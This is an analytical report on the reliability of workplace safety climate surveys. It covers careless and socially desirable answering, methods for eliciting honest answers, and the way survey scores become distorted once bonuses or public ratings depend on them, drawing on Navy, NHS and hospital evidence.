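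The questionnaire also happened to include the item "command leadership is actively involved in the safety program and management of safety matters" twice, as numbers 5 and 43. Perfectly consistent respondents would produce a correlation of 1 between the two. In the data from before 2008 it was 0.69, and some pairs of differently worded items correlated more strongly. This figure makes the answers look somewhat less consistent than they were, because when nearly everyone answers 4 or 5, a few people who waver between the two lower the correlation a lot. But anyone who ticked the same box throughout gave identical answers to both items, which raised it.

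From 2006, the system recorded how long people took to complete the survey. About half finished within ten minutes. Of these, 48.6% gave the same rating to 45 or more of the 52 items, compared with 28.3% of the slower respondents. Fast, uniform answers are consistent with satisficing, but someone with a clear and simple opinion would also answer that way. The researchers also chose the ten-minute cutoff after looking at how uniformity varied with time, which probably makes the difference look larger than it would have with a cutoff chosen in advance.

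Answers became more uniform over the decade. On average, respondents gave their most common rating to about 36 items in 2000 and to more than 40 in 2009. The share of questionnaires on which the most common rating was other than 4 rose from 29.5% in 2002 to 39.8% in 2007. Questionnaires dominated by 5s and those dominated by 3s or lower both became more common, so people under orders were not simply ticking "agree" and pushing scores up.

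The data can get worse without a simple upward bias that an analyst could subtract. Take 100 questionnaires, each with the same box ticked throughout, of which 70 are at 4, 20 at 5 and 10 at 3. Later, 60 are at 4, 26 at 5 and 14 at 3. (The split between 5s and 3s is invented.) The mean barely moves, from 4.10 to 4.12, but the percentage of favourable answers (4 or 5) falls from 90% to 86%.

O'Connor and colleagues found more uniform answers after the 2004 order made the survey compulsory, but they could not establish that the order was the cause. It applied to every squadron at once, so they had no comparison group. They also describe a change that continued over the years, not only when the survey became compulsory. Fatigue with a familiar questionnaire would produce such a drift, and so would real changes in the squadrons, which were flying in two wars for much of the period.

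The questionnaires were also anonymous, so nobody could link one person's answers from different years, and the study can't show that anyone became more careless. Making the survey compulsory brings in people who would previously have declined, and if those people tick the same box for every question, uniform answers become more common even though nobody has changed how they answer. The Navy could have learned much more by making the survey compulsory for a random half of its squadrons in 2004 and for the other half a year later.

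### How often to ask

These problems are a reason to survey less often, but there is also a case for surveying more often. Bergman et al. (2018), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, studied how long a climate score keeps predicting accidents, and recommend more frequent measurement. A score from last spring is a poor guide to a site that has since changed its managers. O'Connor and colleagues also want repeated measurement, but were surprised to find almost no research on how repeated requests affect the answers.

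A site can get some of both by asking fewer people each time. The example site could survey a different random 100 of its 400 staff every quarter, so that each person answers once a year. It would have new figures every three months, but each would have a typical chance error of up to 4.7 points. Shorter questionnaires would help too. O'Connor and colleagues recommend giving people time at work to answer, explaining what the survey is for, and acting on the results. These steps seem likely to improve the quality of the answers more than making the survey compulsory.

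## Why staff give the answer they think is expected

Workers can read every item carefully, remember accurately what happened on site, and still rate safety more favourably than it deserves. This tendency, called social desirability, probably raises most climate scores, but it is hard to establish by how much, and some staff have reasons to answer more harshly than they feel.

### Fooling others and fooling oneself

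The idea of social desirability comes from personality testing. In the 1950s the psychologist A. L. Edwards studied how desirable people found the statements in personality tests, since someone may agree with a statement because it sounds good. He also devised a questionnaire to measure how strongly a person answers in this way. The entry *Edwards Social Desirability Scale (Edwards SDS)* in the UBC Sauder business school's catalogue of questionnaires lists a version with 79 yes-or-no items and another with 39.

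Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, used statements about everyday conduct, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone," instead of symptoms of mental illness. Healthy people will truthfully deny such symptoms, which makes them look as if they are flattering themselves. Crowne (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describes the everyday items as "likely to be untrue of most people". Somebody who claims a dozen of these virtues is therefore probably exaggerating, although a few people may really have them.

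Paulhus (1984), in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, tested 511 undergraduates and found that existing scales mixed self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering answers, with impression management, in which they know their answers are better than the truth. His later 40-item questionnaire, described in UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)*, scores each tendency separately. Agreeing with "I am a completely rational person" counts towards self-deception. Denying "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" counts towards impression management, presumably because people remember whether they have laughed at one.

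Two fitters whose supervisor once told them to work without a harness might both give a 5 to "My supervisor places a strong emphasis on workplace safety." The first likes him and has forgotten the incident, while the second remembers it and gives a 5 anyway. The first has reported her perception correctly, so only the second fitter's answer biases the climate score.

The difference also affects what survey organisers can do about inaccurate answers. In a third study in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, people answered either anonymously or in public. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most in public. Privacy should therefore make the fitter who remembers more likely to answer accurately, but it can't correct the answer of one who has forgotten.

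### What counts as a good answer at work

In a personality test, the desirable answer is the one that makes the respondent look good. The desirable answer is less obvious when the question is about the respondent's employer.

Staff may give favourable answers out of fear, out of loyalty, or to avoid trouble. Greulich, König and Mohr (2024), in *When employees understate their stress*, describe earlier interviews in which employees admitted playing down stressful conditions because they feared losing their job or being shunned. Zou, Xu and colleagues, in *Minimising Social Desirability Bias in Construction Safety Risk Research*, suggest that construction workers may defend their crew's reputation, or sincerely believe that their own crew behaves well. Keiser and Payne (2019), in *Are employee surveys biased?*, point out that management might respond to poor results with tighter supervision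 and training after hours.

These motives need different remedies. Anonymity eases the fear of punishment, but it doesn't remove the incentive to give high scores when a low score would send the whole crew on a Saturday course.

Staff can also gain from a low score. Some of the employees in those earlier interviews said they overstated their stress, and a crew that wants more people or better equipment might likewise rate safety lower than it really thinks it is. A site can therefore have both inflated and deflated ratings, and the average won't show either.

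People also tend to rate themselves more favourably than they rate others. Hausdorf, Risavy and Stanley (2011), in *Interpreting organizational survey results*, analysed two anonymous staff surveys in Canada, one with 1,290 respondents at four healthcare organisations and one with 594 at a consumer packaged goods company. Raters scored how much each item was about the respondent and how much it was about someone else. The more an item was about the respondent, the higher staff rated it, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.50. At the consumer goods company, 96% answered favourably to "In my job, I strive to do my best", while 38% did so when asked whether the company supported their efforts to balance work and personal life. Eight of its ten lowest-rated items were about managers, the company or other people, compared with one of its ten highest.

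Hausdorf and colleagues attribute the gap to a self-serving bias, but their items also covered different subjects. Most staff may do their best at a company that is bad at work-life balance. A better test would use matched pairs, such as "I follow safety procedures" and "My co-workers follow safety procedures". If the whole workforce answers honestly and accurately, the two averages should be about the same, because each employee is also a co-worker of the others. A gap would indicate bias, but not whether staff overrated themselves or underrated their co-workers.

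Most climate items are about managers and co-workers, so scores could be too low if staff judge others too harshly. For example, a supervisor and a crew who share the blame for skipped checks may each think the other was mostly at fault. This would lower scores while fear and loyalty raise them, and nobody can tell from the score which effect is stronger.

It also makes scores from different questionnaires hard to compare. Suppose the example site with 400 staff uses 20 items. Fifteen are about management and average 68% favourable, and five are about the respondent, such as "I work safely", and average 90%, so the overall score is 73.5%. If the site drops its items about the respondent, as Beus and colleagues did when they built their measure, its score falls to 68% even if staff answer the other items exactly as before.

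### Three samples of safety surveys

Keiser and Payne tried to measure how much impression management distorts safety surveys. Staff who rate the safety climate highly also tend to say that they know the safety rules and follow them. This link may be partly real, because people probably learn more about safety where managers care about it. But it may also arise because some people choose flattering answers throughout the questionnaire. Keiser and Payne added a few items on impression management to each survey and checked how much weaker the links between the safety measures became once they allowed for it.

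They used three samples:

- About 750 people who worked in research laboratories at a public university in the United States. The survey offered a raffle for five $100 gift cards.
- 123 laboratory staff at a university in Qatar. The survey collected no names and offered no reward.
- 107 of about 370 employees at an oil and gas company in Qatar. The questionnaire asked for an employee number, because it was part of a study of a safety workshop.

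The samples rated different items on impression management. The Americans rated statements such as "I rarely overindulge" and "I have sometimes had to tell a lie", while the oil and gas staff rated claims that are harder to believe, such as "I have never broken a traffic law" and "I have never lost my temper".

Keiser and Payne calculated the change for each pair of safety measures. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If r0 is the correlation before allowing for impression management and r1 is the correlation afterwards, then:

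reduction in shared variance = (r0² − r1²) ÷ r0²

In the American sample, the correlation between safety knowledge and safety climate fell from 0.50 to 0.41, so the shared variance fell by 33%, from 0.25 to 0.168. The average reduction across all pairs was 28% in the American sample, 35% in the Qatari laboratories and 11% at the oil and gas company. Keiser and Payne conclude that impression management accounts for up to a third of the variance in the relationships between safety measures.

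### Problems with the averages

The averages give every pair the same weight, including pairs that were barely correlated to begin with. Among the Americans, the correlation between safety participation (how actively people promote safety) and the injuries and incidents they reported went from −0.08 to −0.04, which the formula turns into a reduction of 75%. Without the four pairs whose correlations started between −0.1 and 0.1, the American average falls from 28% to about 21%.

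The formula gives a negative result when a correlation gets stronger, but Keiser and Payne entered these cases as 0%. This matters most in the Qatari laboratories, where several correlations grew. Their average of 35% also includes six pairs in which one measure was personality. Without those pairs, it is 31%.

An average that treats strong and weak links alike is not very informative about climate. It is better to add up the shared variance of all the pairs that include climate, before and after, and compare the totals. The last row of the table does this with Keiser and Payne's published correlations, with increases offsetting reductions.

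| | US laboratories | Qatari laboratories | Oil and gas company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of climate with impression management | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Correlation of climate with knowledge, before and after | 0.50, 0.41 | 0.66, 0.65 | 0.59, 0.56 |
| Reduction for that pair | 33% | 3% | 10% |
| Average reduction that Keiser and Payne report | 28% | 35% | 11% |
| Reduction in total, pairs with climate only | 30% | 10% | 8% |

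The American result holds up, because the correlations with climate there were all at least 0.2 in size and all fell. In the other two samples, the effect on climate was much smaller, and neither showed a statistically significant correlation between climate and impression management.

Part of the difference may come from the method. With about 750 people, Keiser and Payne could fit a statistical model that allows for the unreliability of short scales. The smaller samples only allowed simple correlations, which correct too little when the scale is unreliable. That could explain the low figure for the Qatari laboratories, where the scale had a reliability of 0.63 (1 would be perfect), but not the oil and gas result, where the reliability was 0.91. Keiser and Payne suggest that oil workers may answer more candidly because the danger is more obvious to them, which is plausible but untested.

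The oil and gas figure also depends heavily on the 11 of 107 respondents who withheld their employee number. When Keiser and Payne left them out, the average reduction fell from 11% to 2%, and none of the eight correlations with climate became weaker.

A high score on a social desirability scale can also be accurate. The questionnaire in the Qatari laboratories included the item "I have done unsafe things that I don't tell other people about". Careful people will honestly disagree with it and also report that they follow safety rules. In the statistical analysis, their honest answers then count as impression management.

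Social desirability scales partly measure personality. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* reports two studies in which trainee army officers completed such scales when they applied and again three years later. They scored higher as applicants, when they had more reason to impress, so the scales picked up some faking. But trainees who scored high the first time tended to score high again, which suggests a stable trait. Conscientious people may take more care at work and have fewer faults to admit.

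Keiser and Payne tried to allow for this in the Qatari laboratories by adding a short personality test. Personality explained an average of 12% of the overlap between impression management and the safety measures. This is probably an underestimate, because the test had only five usable items and showed no correlation with climate, whereas larger reviews do find a correlation.

There is also evidence that the bias matters less than feared. Keiser and Payne discuss a 2009 meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, which found that the links between climate and both safety behaviour and accidents did not differ significantly between studies using staff's own reports and those using supervisors' ratings or official records. However, 97% of the studies of individual safety behaviour relied on self-reports, so the comparison included very few studies that used other sources.

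### Correlations and averages

Even if the 28% were exact, it would not mean that climate scores are 28% too high. Suppose all 400 staff at the example site add half a point to every rating, and no rating goes past the top of the scale. The site's mean rises by half a point, but the correlations between measures stay the same because everyone moves together, so Keiser and Payne's method would not detect the shift. Now suppose half the staff add a quarter of a point to every rating and the other half subtract a quarter. The mean stays the same, but the correlations change.

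Their data allow a rough guess at how much impression management could shift a site's mean rating. In the American sample, climate ratings had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.76 points on the five-point scale, and correlated at 0.31 with impression management. People one standard deviation above average on impression management therefore tended to rate the climate about 0.24 points higher than average. If something made the whole workforce more anxious to impress by that amount, and if the link is causal, the site's mean would rise by about 0.24 without any change in safety. The true figure may be smaller, because the scales partly measure honest virtue, or larger, because they are unreliable.

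The estimate shows what would happen if the pressure changed, but it can't show how inflated the score was to begin with, because no group in the study is known to have answered completely honestly.

### Understating stress

Greulich and colleagues directly asked 200 employees in Germany, recruited through personal contacts, whether they would answer honestly if their employer ran a survey on stress at work. They asked participants to imagine such a survey and promised that answers would be anonymous, that an outsider would analyse them, and that results would not be shown separately for any group smaller than five. Participants answered ten questions about their actual jobs, such as how often they felt emotionally exhausted, then rated statements about what they would do in such a survey, including whether they would "slightly downplay circumstances that burden me".

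The average on these statements was 2.42 out of 5, so the typical participant leaned towards saying they would not do it. People who felt less sure of their anonymity reported a stronger intention to understate, by 0.21 points for each one-point drop in felt anonymity, after allowing for three other factors. People high in neuroticism, meaning they worry easily, also reported a stronger intention to understate. Job insecurity and trust in the supervisor made no detectable difference. Greulich and colleagues think the result for job insecurity may be due to German employment law, which makes dismissal difficult.

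These effects are small, with felt anonymity alone accounting for less than 4% of the variation in the intention to understate. Everyone read the same instructions, so the differences in felt anonymity came from the participants, not the survey. A suspicious person might both doubt the promise of anonymity and plan to answer cautiously, in which case a stronger promise would change neither.

It is also unclear whether the people who said they would understate actually did so. Their answers did not differ significantly from other people's on any of the ten questions about their jobs. They may not have understated, perhaps because they were answering researchers and not their employer. Or they may have had worse jobs and hidden it just enough to look average. Nobody can tell which without an independent measure of the jobs.

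The study shows that a promise of anonymity doesn't convince everyone. Felt anonymity averaged 3.35 out of 5, even though the instructions included almost every assurance an employer could give. One participant commented that smaller organisations can't guarantee anonymity at all.

### Anonymity and outside administration

Making a survey anonymous is the usual remedy, and Paulhus's comparison of anonymous and public answers supports it. But few employers make staff rate their managers in public. Realistically, they choose between different ways of promising privacy, and there is weaker evidence that this choice affects answers. Greulich and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis by Singer, von Thurn and Miller, which found that such promises had only small effects on how people respond.

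Keiser and Payne's oil and gas survey can't show how anonymity affects answers, because people chose for themselves whether to give their employee number. The 96 who gave it and the 11 who didn't had nearly the same average climate rating (4.24 and 4.18), but those who refused may have been the most worried. A company could test the effect by randomly assigning half its staff to log in by name and the other half to use a shared link.

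Climate surveys are particularly hard to make anonymous because climate is a property of groups, so researchers have to know which crew each form came from. If the form also asks for age and sex, the only woman over 50 in a crew of six can be identified. Most sites lose little by dropping such questions. Merging small crews does more harm, because it hides the differences between supervisors that the survey is meant to find.

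Keiser and Payne, and Greulich and colleagues, suggest that having an outside body run the survey should also reassure staff, but neither group tested this. Zohar and Luria's researchers collected the forms themselves and reached a high response rate, which suggests that workers were willing to take part. An outsider can prevent a manager from seeing who gave a low score, but staff may still be motivated by loyalty or a wish to avoid extra training, because management still sees the crew's average.

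A change in how the survey is collected can also look like a change in safety. If the example site collected paper forms in a sealed box in year one and moved to a company login in year two, some staff may have answered more cautiously the second time. That would tend to raise the score, which is consistent with the site's 8-point rise.

### Changing the questions

Zou and colleagues recommend asking about other people, so that respondents describe themselves without noticing. Instead of "What is your attitude towards safety learning and training?", a researcher would ask what co-workers generally think of it. Keiser and Payne similarly suggest replacing, for example, "I use the correct personal protective equipment" with a statement about the work group.

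Most climate items already ask about other people rather than the respondent, but it is doubtful that the answers reveal what respondents hide about themselves. If people rate others more harshly than themselves, as Hausdorf and colleagues argue, a lower answer about co-workers may only reflect that harshness.

Zou and colleagues also suggest forgiving wording, which makes an unwelcome answer easier to give. Their example begins "Accidents happen from time to time in construction projects" and then asks for the respondent's view of an accident. This opening might also lead people to give an answer they do not believe. If a survey switched to such wording from one year to the next, the two years' results would no longer be comparable.

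Another of their suggestions is to ask people to respond quickly, before they have time to invent an answer. In the US Navy's survey, people who finished within ten minutes were much more likely to give every question the same rating, so asking staff to hurry might lead to careless answers instead of polite ones.

Finally, Zou and colleagues propose adding a social desirability scale and treating the data as unusable if scores on it correlate significantly with the survey answers. This seems too strict. With 400 respondents, a correlation of 0.1 is already significant, although it means only 1% of variance is shared, and conscientious staff could produce it by answering truthfully. They tested none of their proposals.

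### Hiding the answer in chance

Randomised response protects people by making a single answer uninformative. Zou and colleagues explain that each person answers the sensitive question with a known probability and otherwise answers a harmless one.

Suppose each worker at the example site rolls a die in private. Those who roll 1 to 4 answer "Has your supervisor told you to skip a safety check in the past month?" Those who roll 5 or 6 answer "Were you born between January and June?" A supervisor who sees a "yes" can't tell which question the worker answered. About half of all people are born in those months, so:

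share of "yes" = (2/3 × share told to skip a check) + (1/3 × 1/2)

If 30% of the 400 staff answer "yes", the harmless question accounts for about 16.7 percentage points. Dividing the remaining 13.3 points by 2/3 gives an estimate that 20% of staff were told to skip a check.

The die protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise. If everyone had answered the sensitive question directly and honestly, the typical chance error on the 20% would be 2 points. With the die it is 3.4 points, and reducing it to 2 would take about three times as many respondents. For a crew of ten the error is about 22 points, so the method is too imprecise for comparing supervisors.

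The method also depends on staff following the instructions. If a tenth of them distrust the die and tick "no" whatever they roll, the share of "yes" falls from 30% to 27%, and the estimate falls from 20% to 15.5%.

In a list experiment, researchers randomly split staff into two halves. One half gets a list of four harmless statements, such as "I drove to work today". The other half gets the same four plus "My supervisor has told me to skip a safety check in the past month." Each person reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, the difference of 0.2 means about 20% of staff were told to skip a check.

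This is even less precise. With 200 people in each half, and counts that typically vary by about 0.9 from person to person, the chance error on the 20% is about 9 points. The designers also have to choose harmless statements that hardly anyone will find all true, since a person who reports five out of five reveals the sensitive answer.

Neither method suits a whole climate questionnaire, with dozens of items rated from 1 to 5. They work better as a check on one or two important items in a large company. A company with 4,000 staff could put the question directly to a random half and run a list experiment with the other half. The gap between the two estimates would show roughly how much staff hold back when asked directly, which Keiser and Payne's correlations can't show. The chance error on the gap would be about 4 points, so a gap of 10 points would probably be distinguishable from chance,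 but one of 5 could easily be chance.

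## What happens when a survey score becomes a target

Staff distort their answers slightly even when little depends on the score. Once a bonus, a ranking or a contract depends on it, managers have a reason to influence the answers too. They may also neglect whatever the survey doesn't cover.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law in the mid-1970s in a paper on British monetary policy, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984). The authorities had changed their approach to controlling money in 1971, and Goodhart calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". His law is that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when officials try to use it as a means of control.

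*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, to some extent, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children anyway. The correlation was real, but it held only while nobody interfered with ring sales.

Researchers might find that sites with higher climate scores have fewer injuries. If they found this where little depended on the score, the link may not hold once high scores earn a bonus, because managers will then behave differently.

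People usually quote a shorter version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which FORRT's open research glossary credits to Strathern in 1997 in its entry *Goodhart's Law*. Her version is stronger than Goodhart's, which described a tendency in the relationship between two quantities. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes how broadly people now interpret the original.

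Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programs, made a related claim at about the same time, or arguably earlier. He argued that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law implies only that the number stops being informative, but Campbell also expected the activity being measured to get worse.

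One of Campbell's examples is American police forces that were judged on the share of crimes they solved. Some raised the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic unreliable. Some also let burglars have lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including ones they probably hadn't committed, which corrupted the justice system. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

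He also expected that once respondents knew how officials would use an opinion survey, there would be campaigns for particular answers, something like ballot-box stuffing, and exaggerated complaints. He advised evaluating programs rather than people, and leaving questions about supervisors' efficiency out of such surveys, because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage the evaluation. This advice would be hard to apply to safety climate surveys, since so many of their items are about supervisors.

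### Where a manager's hours go

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward output. They argue that when a job has several parts, a bonus makes people work harder and also draws their attention to the parts it rewards.

Suppose a hypothetical manager has ten hours a month to spend on safety. An hour spent fixing hazards adds half a point to the climate score, because staff notice the repairs. An hour spent on the survey itself, perhaps reminding staff how much the site has improved, adds two points. The company pays the manager a bonus of $100 a point, so an hour of repairs earns $50 and an hour on the survey earns $200. A manager who cares only about the bonus will spend all ten hours on the survey, raising the score by 20 points and earning $2,000 without fixing any hazards.

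A bigger bonus doesn't help. At $1,000 a point, an hour on the survey still pays four times as much as an hour of repairs. With no bonus, neither use of the time pays more, so the manager has no financial reason to refuse if the company asks for repairs. This assumes that people do some work without a bonus. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers may enjoy working up to a point, and within that limit they are willing to divide their effort as the employer prefers.

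They prove a version of this result for a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without any of the unmeasured qualities, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

The problem doesn't require trickery. Staff can only rate what they see, so suppose the manager divides time between visible repairs and testing emergency shut-off valves, which most staff never think about. The company can reward repairs through the survey but can't observe the testing. If the measure has no random error, and the manager does some testing without being paid for it, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula comes to:

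best reward for an hour of repairs = value of the hour − (hours of testing it displaces × value of an hour of testing)

Suppose an hour of repairs is worth $40 to the company and an hour of testing is worth $60. If each extra hour of repairs displaces half an hour of testing, the best bonus is 40 − 30 = $10 per hour of repairs. If it displaces 54 minutes, the result is 40 − 54 = −$14, so the company should pay no bonus. Random error in the measure reduces the best bonus further if the manager dislikes risk. If repairs instead make testing easier, perhaps because the crew is already next to the valve, the best bonus is more than $40.

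### When managers don't chase the score

The prediction that the manager will spend all ten hours on the survey depends on the manager caring only about money, running no risk of being caught, and being able to change the score easily.

Many managers take pride in a safe site. Suppose this one gets satisfaction worth $60 from each hour of repairs. At $100 a point, an hour spent on the survey is still worth more to the manager than an hour of repairs, $200 against $110. At $20 a point, the hour of repairs is worth more, $70 against $40. In this example, the manager prefers repairs whenever the bonus is below $40 a point, so the size of the bonus matters after all.

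Pride may also fade. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) divides people who work under targets into four types: "saints", who report their own failures; "honest triers", who neither advertise failures nor fiddle the data; "reactive gamers", who share the goals but will game the system when they have reason and opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who don't share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood worry that honest people will see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming too. Honest reporting doesn't make a service safe, either. Their example of an honest trier is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which did not try to conceal very high death rates in its heart surgery for children.

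The penalty needed to deter gaming also depends on the chance of being caught. If the company has a 10% chance of discovering what the manager did, and would then withhold the bonus and impose a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $13,000 for ten hours of repairs to be the better choice. If the chance is 50%, a penalty of just over $1,000 is enough. But coached answers are hard to detect, because a sincere "agree" and a coached one look the same on the form.

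Finally, it may be hard to raise the score by working on the survey itself. Suppose the first hour on the survey adds 2 points, the next 1.5, then 1, then 0.5, and later hours add nothing. The manager does best by spending three hours on the survey and seven on repairs. The score rises by 8 points, as it did at the example site with 400 staff, but only 3.5 of those points come from repairs.

Employers can also make it harder for managers to raise scores without making repairs. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that restricting a competing activity can substitute for paying more for the activity the employer wants. If an outside body runs the survey and the company forbids managers to discuss it with staff, managers can earn the bonus only by making repairs, and the bonus works as intended. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, and it wouldn't affect staff who give high ratings because they like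 their manager and know about the bonus.

### Rewards for running a survey and rewards for a high score

American hospitals have several outside reasons to survey their staff. The Joint Commission, the main hospital accreditor, has for years had a standard that leaders should regularly evaluate safety culture with a valid and reliable tool.

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, adopted the Patient Safety Structural Measure in 2024. Hospitals declare whether they follow a list of safety practices in five areas, and earn a point for an area only if they follow every practice in it. One of the practices is to survey staff across the hospital with a validated questionnaire every year, or every two years with shorter surveys of selected units in between, and to share the results with the board and staff. Hospitals can lose part of their annual payment increase for not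 submitting answers, but not for answering "no".

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that gives hospitals letter grades for safety, has asked hospitals whether they measure safety culture and whether they consider the survey's response rate and the use of its results when they evaluate senior leaders.

These rules reward running a survey, getting people to answer it, or using the results. A hospital can satisfy them whether 40% or 90% of its answers are favourable, so managers have little direct reason to inflate the score, but the rules have side effects. A hospital that only needs to have run a survey can send out a long questionnaire and do little with the answers, and staff will probably respond with little thought the next time. Rewarding the response rate encourages managers to press reluctant staff to respond, which may bring in uniform answers like those that became more common in the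 US Navy's survey after it became compulsory. Rewarding the use of results comes closest to what a regulator wants, but hospitals largely report this themselves.

It also matters whether an executive's bonus depends on the response rate or on the answers. An executive with a bonus for getting 70% of staff to respond will want to send reminders, while one with a bonus for 70% favourable answers will want to change what people say. Some arrangements attach stakes to the result, such as a NASA contract that required measurable improvement in the agency's safety culture.

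Even the milder rules can create pressure indirectly. Once a hospital has to show its board the results, the board can compare them with AHRQ's database average and ask the chief executive why the hospital is 6 points below it. The average then becomes a target for the chief executive, even though no rule set it as one.

### Waiting times and ambulances in England

There is little evidence on what happens when a climate score carries high stakes, but targets with serious consequences have been well studied in the English health service. From 2001 to 2005, the government rated each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services) from zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score, and a few "key targets" counted most. Newspapers published the results, and the chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs.

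Reported performance improved in England's ambulance services and emergency departments. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compared the four UK countries, which all wanted ambulances to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Only England made this part of a public rating, and only England met it. The comparison with Wales is the most useful because both countries had set 2001 as the deadline. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* reports that, according to official figures, England had met its emergency department waiting targets by 2004, while waits did not improve in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, which had no such targets.

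The improvement came with distortions. *Space, place and (waiting) time* describes a plan to cut the longest wait for a hospital admission from about 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005. Waits started to fall, but hospitals treated few extra patients. They met the targets by taking people who had waited longest ahead of people with more urgent needs. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair that many family doctors' practices had responded to a target to see patients within 48 hours by refusing to book appointments further ahead. The figures are also in doubt. Bevan and Hamblin include evidence of gaming in the English ambulance data, which Hamblin analysed after inspectors raised concerns. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), Bevan and Hood suggest that manipulated data helped trusts to meet some of their targets.

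Bevan and Hood describe three ways of responding to targets that were common in the Soviet economy, and Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, found all three in British public services, from documents and interviews with senior officials. Each could happen with a climate score:

- A ratchet effect occurs when next year's target depends on this year's result. Bevan and Hood quote the advice that a wise Soviet director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A site manager who must gain 2 points every year has a reason to put off some improvements until next year.
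- A threshold effect occurs when everyone has to reach the same level. If a company requires 75% favourable answers at every site, a site at 85% can let things slide.
- Output distortion means neglecting what the target leaves out, as with the shut-off valves.

The NHS evidence that managers respond strongly to public ratings probably applies to any score, including one from an opinion survey. The data problems apply less directly. A climate score is harder to inflate than a recorded response time, because a manager can alter the response time alone but would have to change the answers of many people who fill in their forms privately. But an inflated climate score is also much harder to expose. An inspector can compare a response time with the log of the emergency call, while there is no independent record of what a nurse really thinks of her supervisor.

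Survey scores also differ from ambulance response times because a favourable answer has no value in itself. An ambulance that arrives in seven minutes instead of ten helps the patient, whatever the service's motive.

### Injuries that staff don't report

Injury counts are a closer comparison, because they also depend on what staff are willing to tell their employer. Keiser and Payne cite research by Probst and colleagues estimating that employees don't report 50% to 70% of workplace injuries to their organisation. The true number would then be two to just over three times the recorded number. Workers say they don't report injuries because they fear the consequences.

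Small changes in reporting can outweigh changes in safety. Suppose a company has 100 injuries a year and staff report 40. It then offers every crew a bonus for a low injury count, and staff report only 30 of the next year's 100 injuries. Recorded injuries fall 25%, but the site is no safer. Another company with the same starting figures makes it easier to speak up. Injuries fall from 100 to 80, but staff now report 60% of them, so recorded injuries rise from 40 to 48.

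The 50% to 70% figure shows how much staff can leave out of injury reports when they have a reason to, but it isn't evidence about targets because it doesn't compare workplaces that reward low counts with workplaces that don't. It probably overstates the risk for an anonymous survey. An injury report has a name on it and may lead to paperwork or an investigation, while a low rating on an anonymous form has little consequence for the respondent. But a crew whose bonus depends on the average survey score has the same motive to misreport as a crew rewarded for low injury counts, and ticking "agree" is easier than hiding an injury.

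Underreporting also weakens the obvious check on a climate score, which is whether high-scoring sites have few injuries. Where workers fear their managers, both the ratings and the injury record may look good, so fear alone could make high scores appear to go with low injury rates across sites. Research would often miss this. Keiser and Payne report that, of the studies of individual workers' accidents and injuries in the 2009 meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, 92% relied on workers' own reports and 8% used medical or official records.

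### The case for accountability

The argument for attaching stakes to survey results is that organisations may otherwise ignore them. Bevan and Hamblin recall that Florence Nightingale, who used death rates to press for better army barracks, kept reminding herself that "reports are not self executive".

Hibbard and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on hospital reporting in Wisconsin. A report ranked 24 hospitals on deaths and complications, and the researchers publicised it through a website, a newspaper insert and libraries. Managers at a second set of hospitals received a private report, and a third set received none. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. Patients did not move to the higher-rated hospitals, and managers hadn't expected them to. The managers acted because they were worried about their hospitals'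 reputations.

Bevan and Hamblin find the same pattern elsewhere. Scottish health officials published comparisons of hospital results for years but deliberately avoided anything like a league table. They found that hospital staff rarely used the data. New York State publicly identified hospitals with unusually high death rates after heart bypass surgery, and by 1992 it had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate for the operation of any state. Critics argued that such reports give surgeons a reason to turn away the sickest patients.

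This is good evidence that publicity gets managers to act, and a serious objection to keeping climate scores private. Navy commanders could keep the results from their squadrons, which probably contributed to the careless answering. But the reports in Wisconsin and New York counted deaths and complications, which hospitals can't easily improve by talking to the people who supply the data, whereas a manager with a poor climate score can try to do that at every survey.

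Targets may also damage the trust that honest answers depend on. In New Zealand, the government required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four organisations to find out why gaming varied between them and over time. Commenting on that study in *Beyond Targets*, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) argue that tight targets come from a lack of trust in professionals and may have made it worse. They prefer national goals with local measures agreed on by patients, providers and central agencies. Hamblin had earlier co-written the 2009 paper on ambulances, which argued that a measurement system has to threaten reputations to have an effect.

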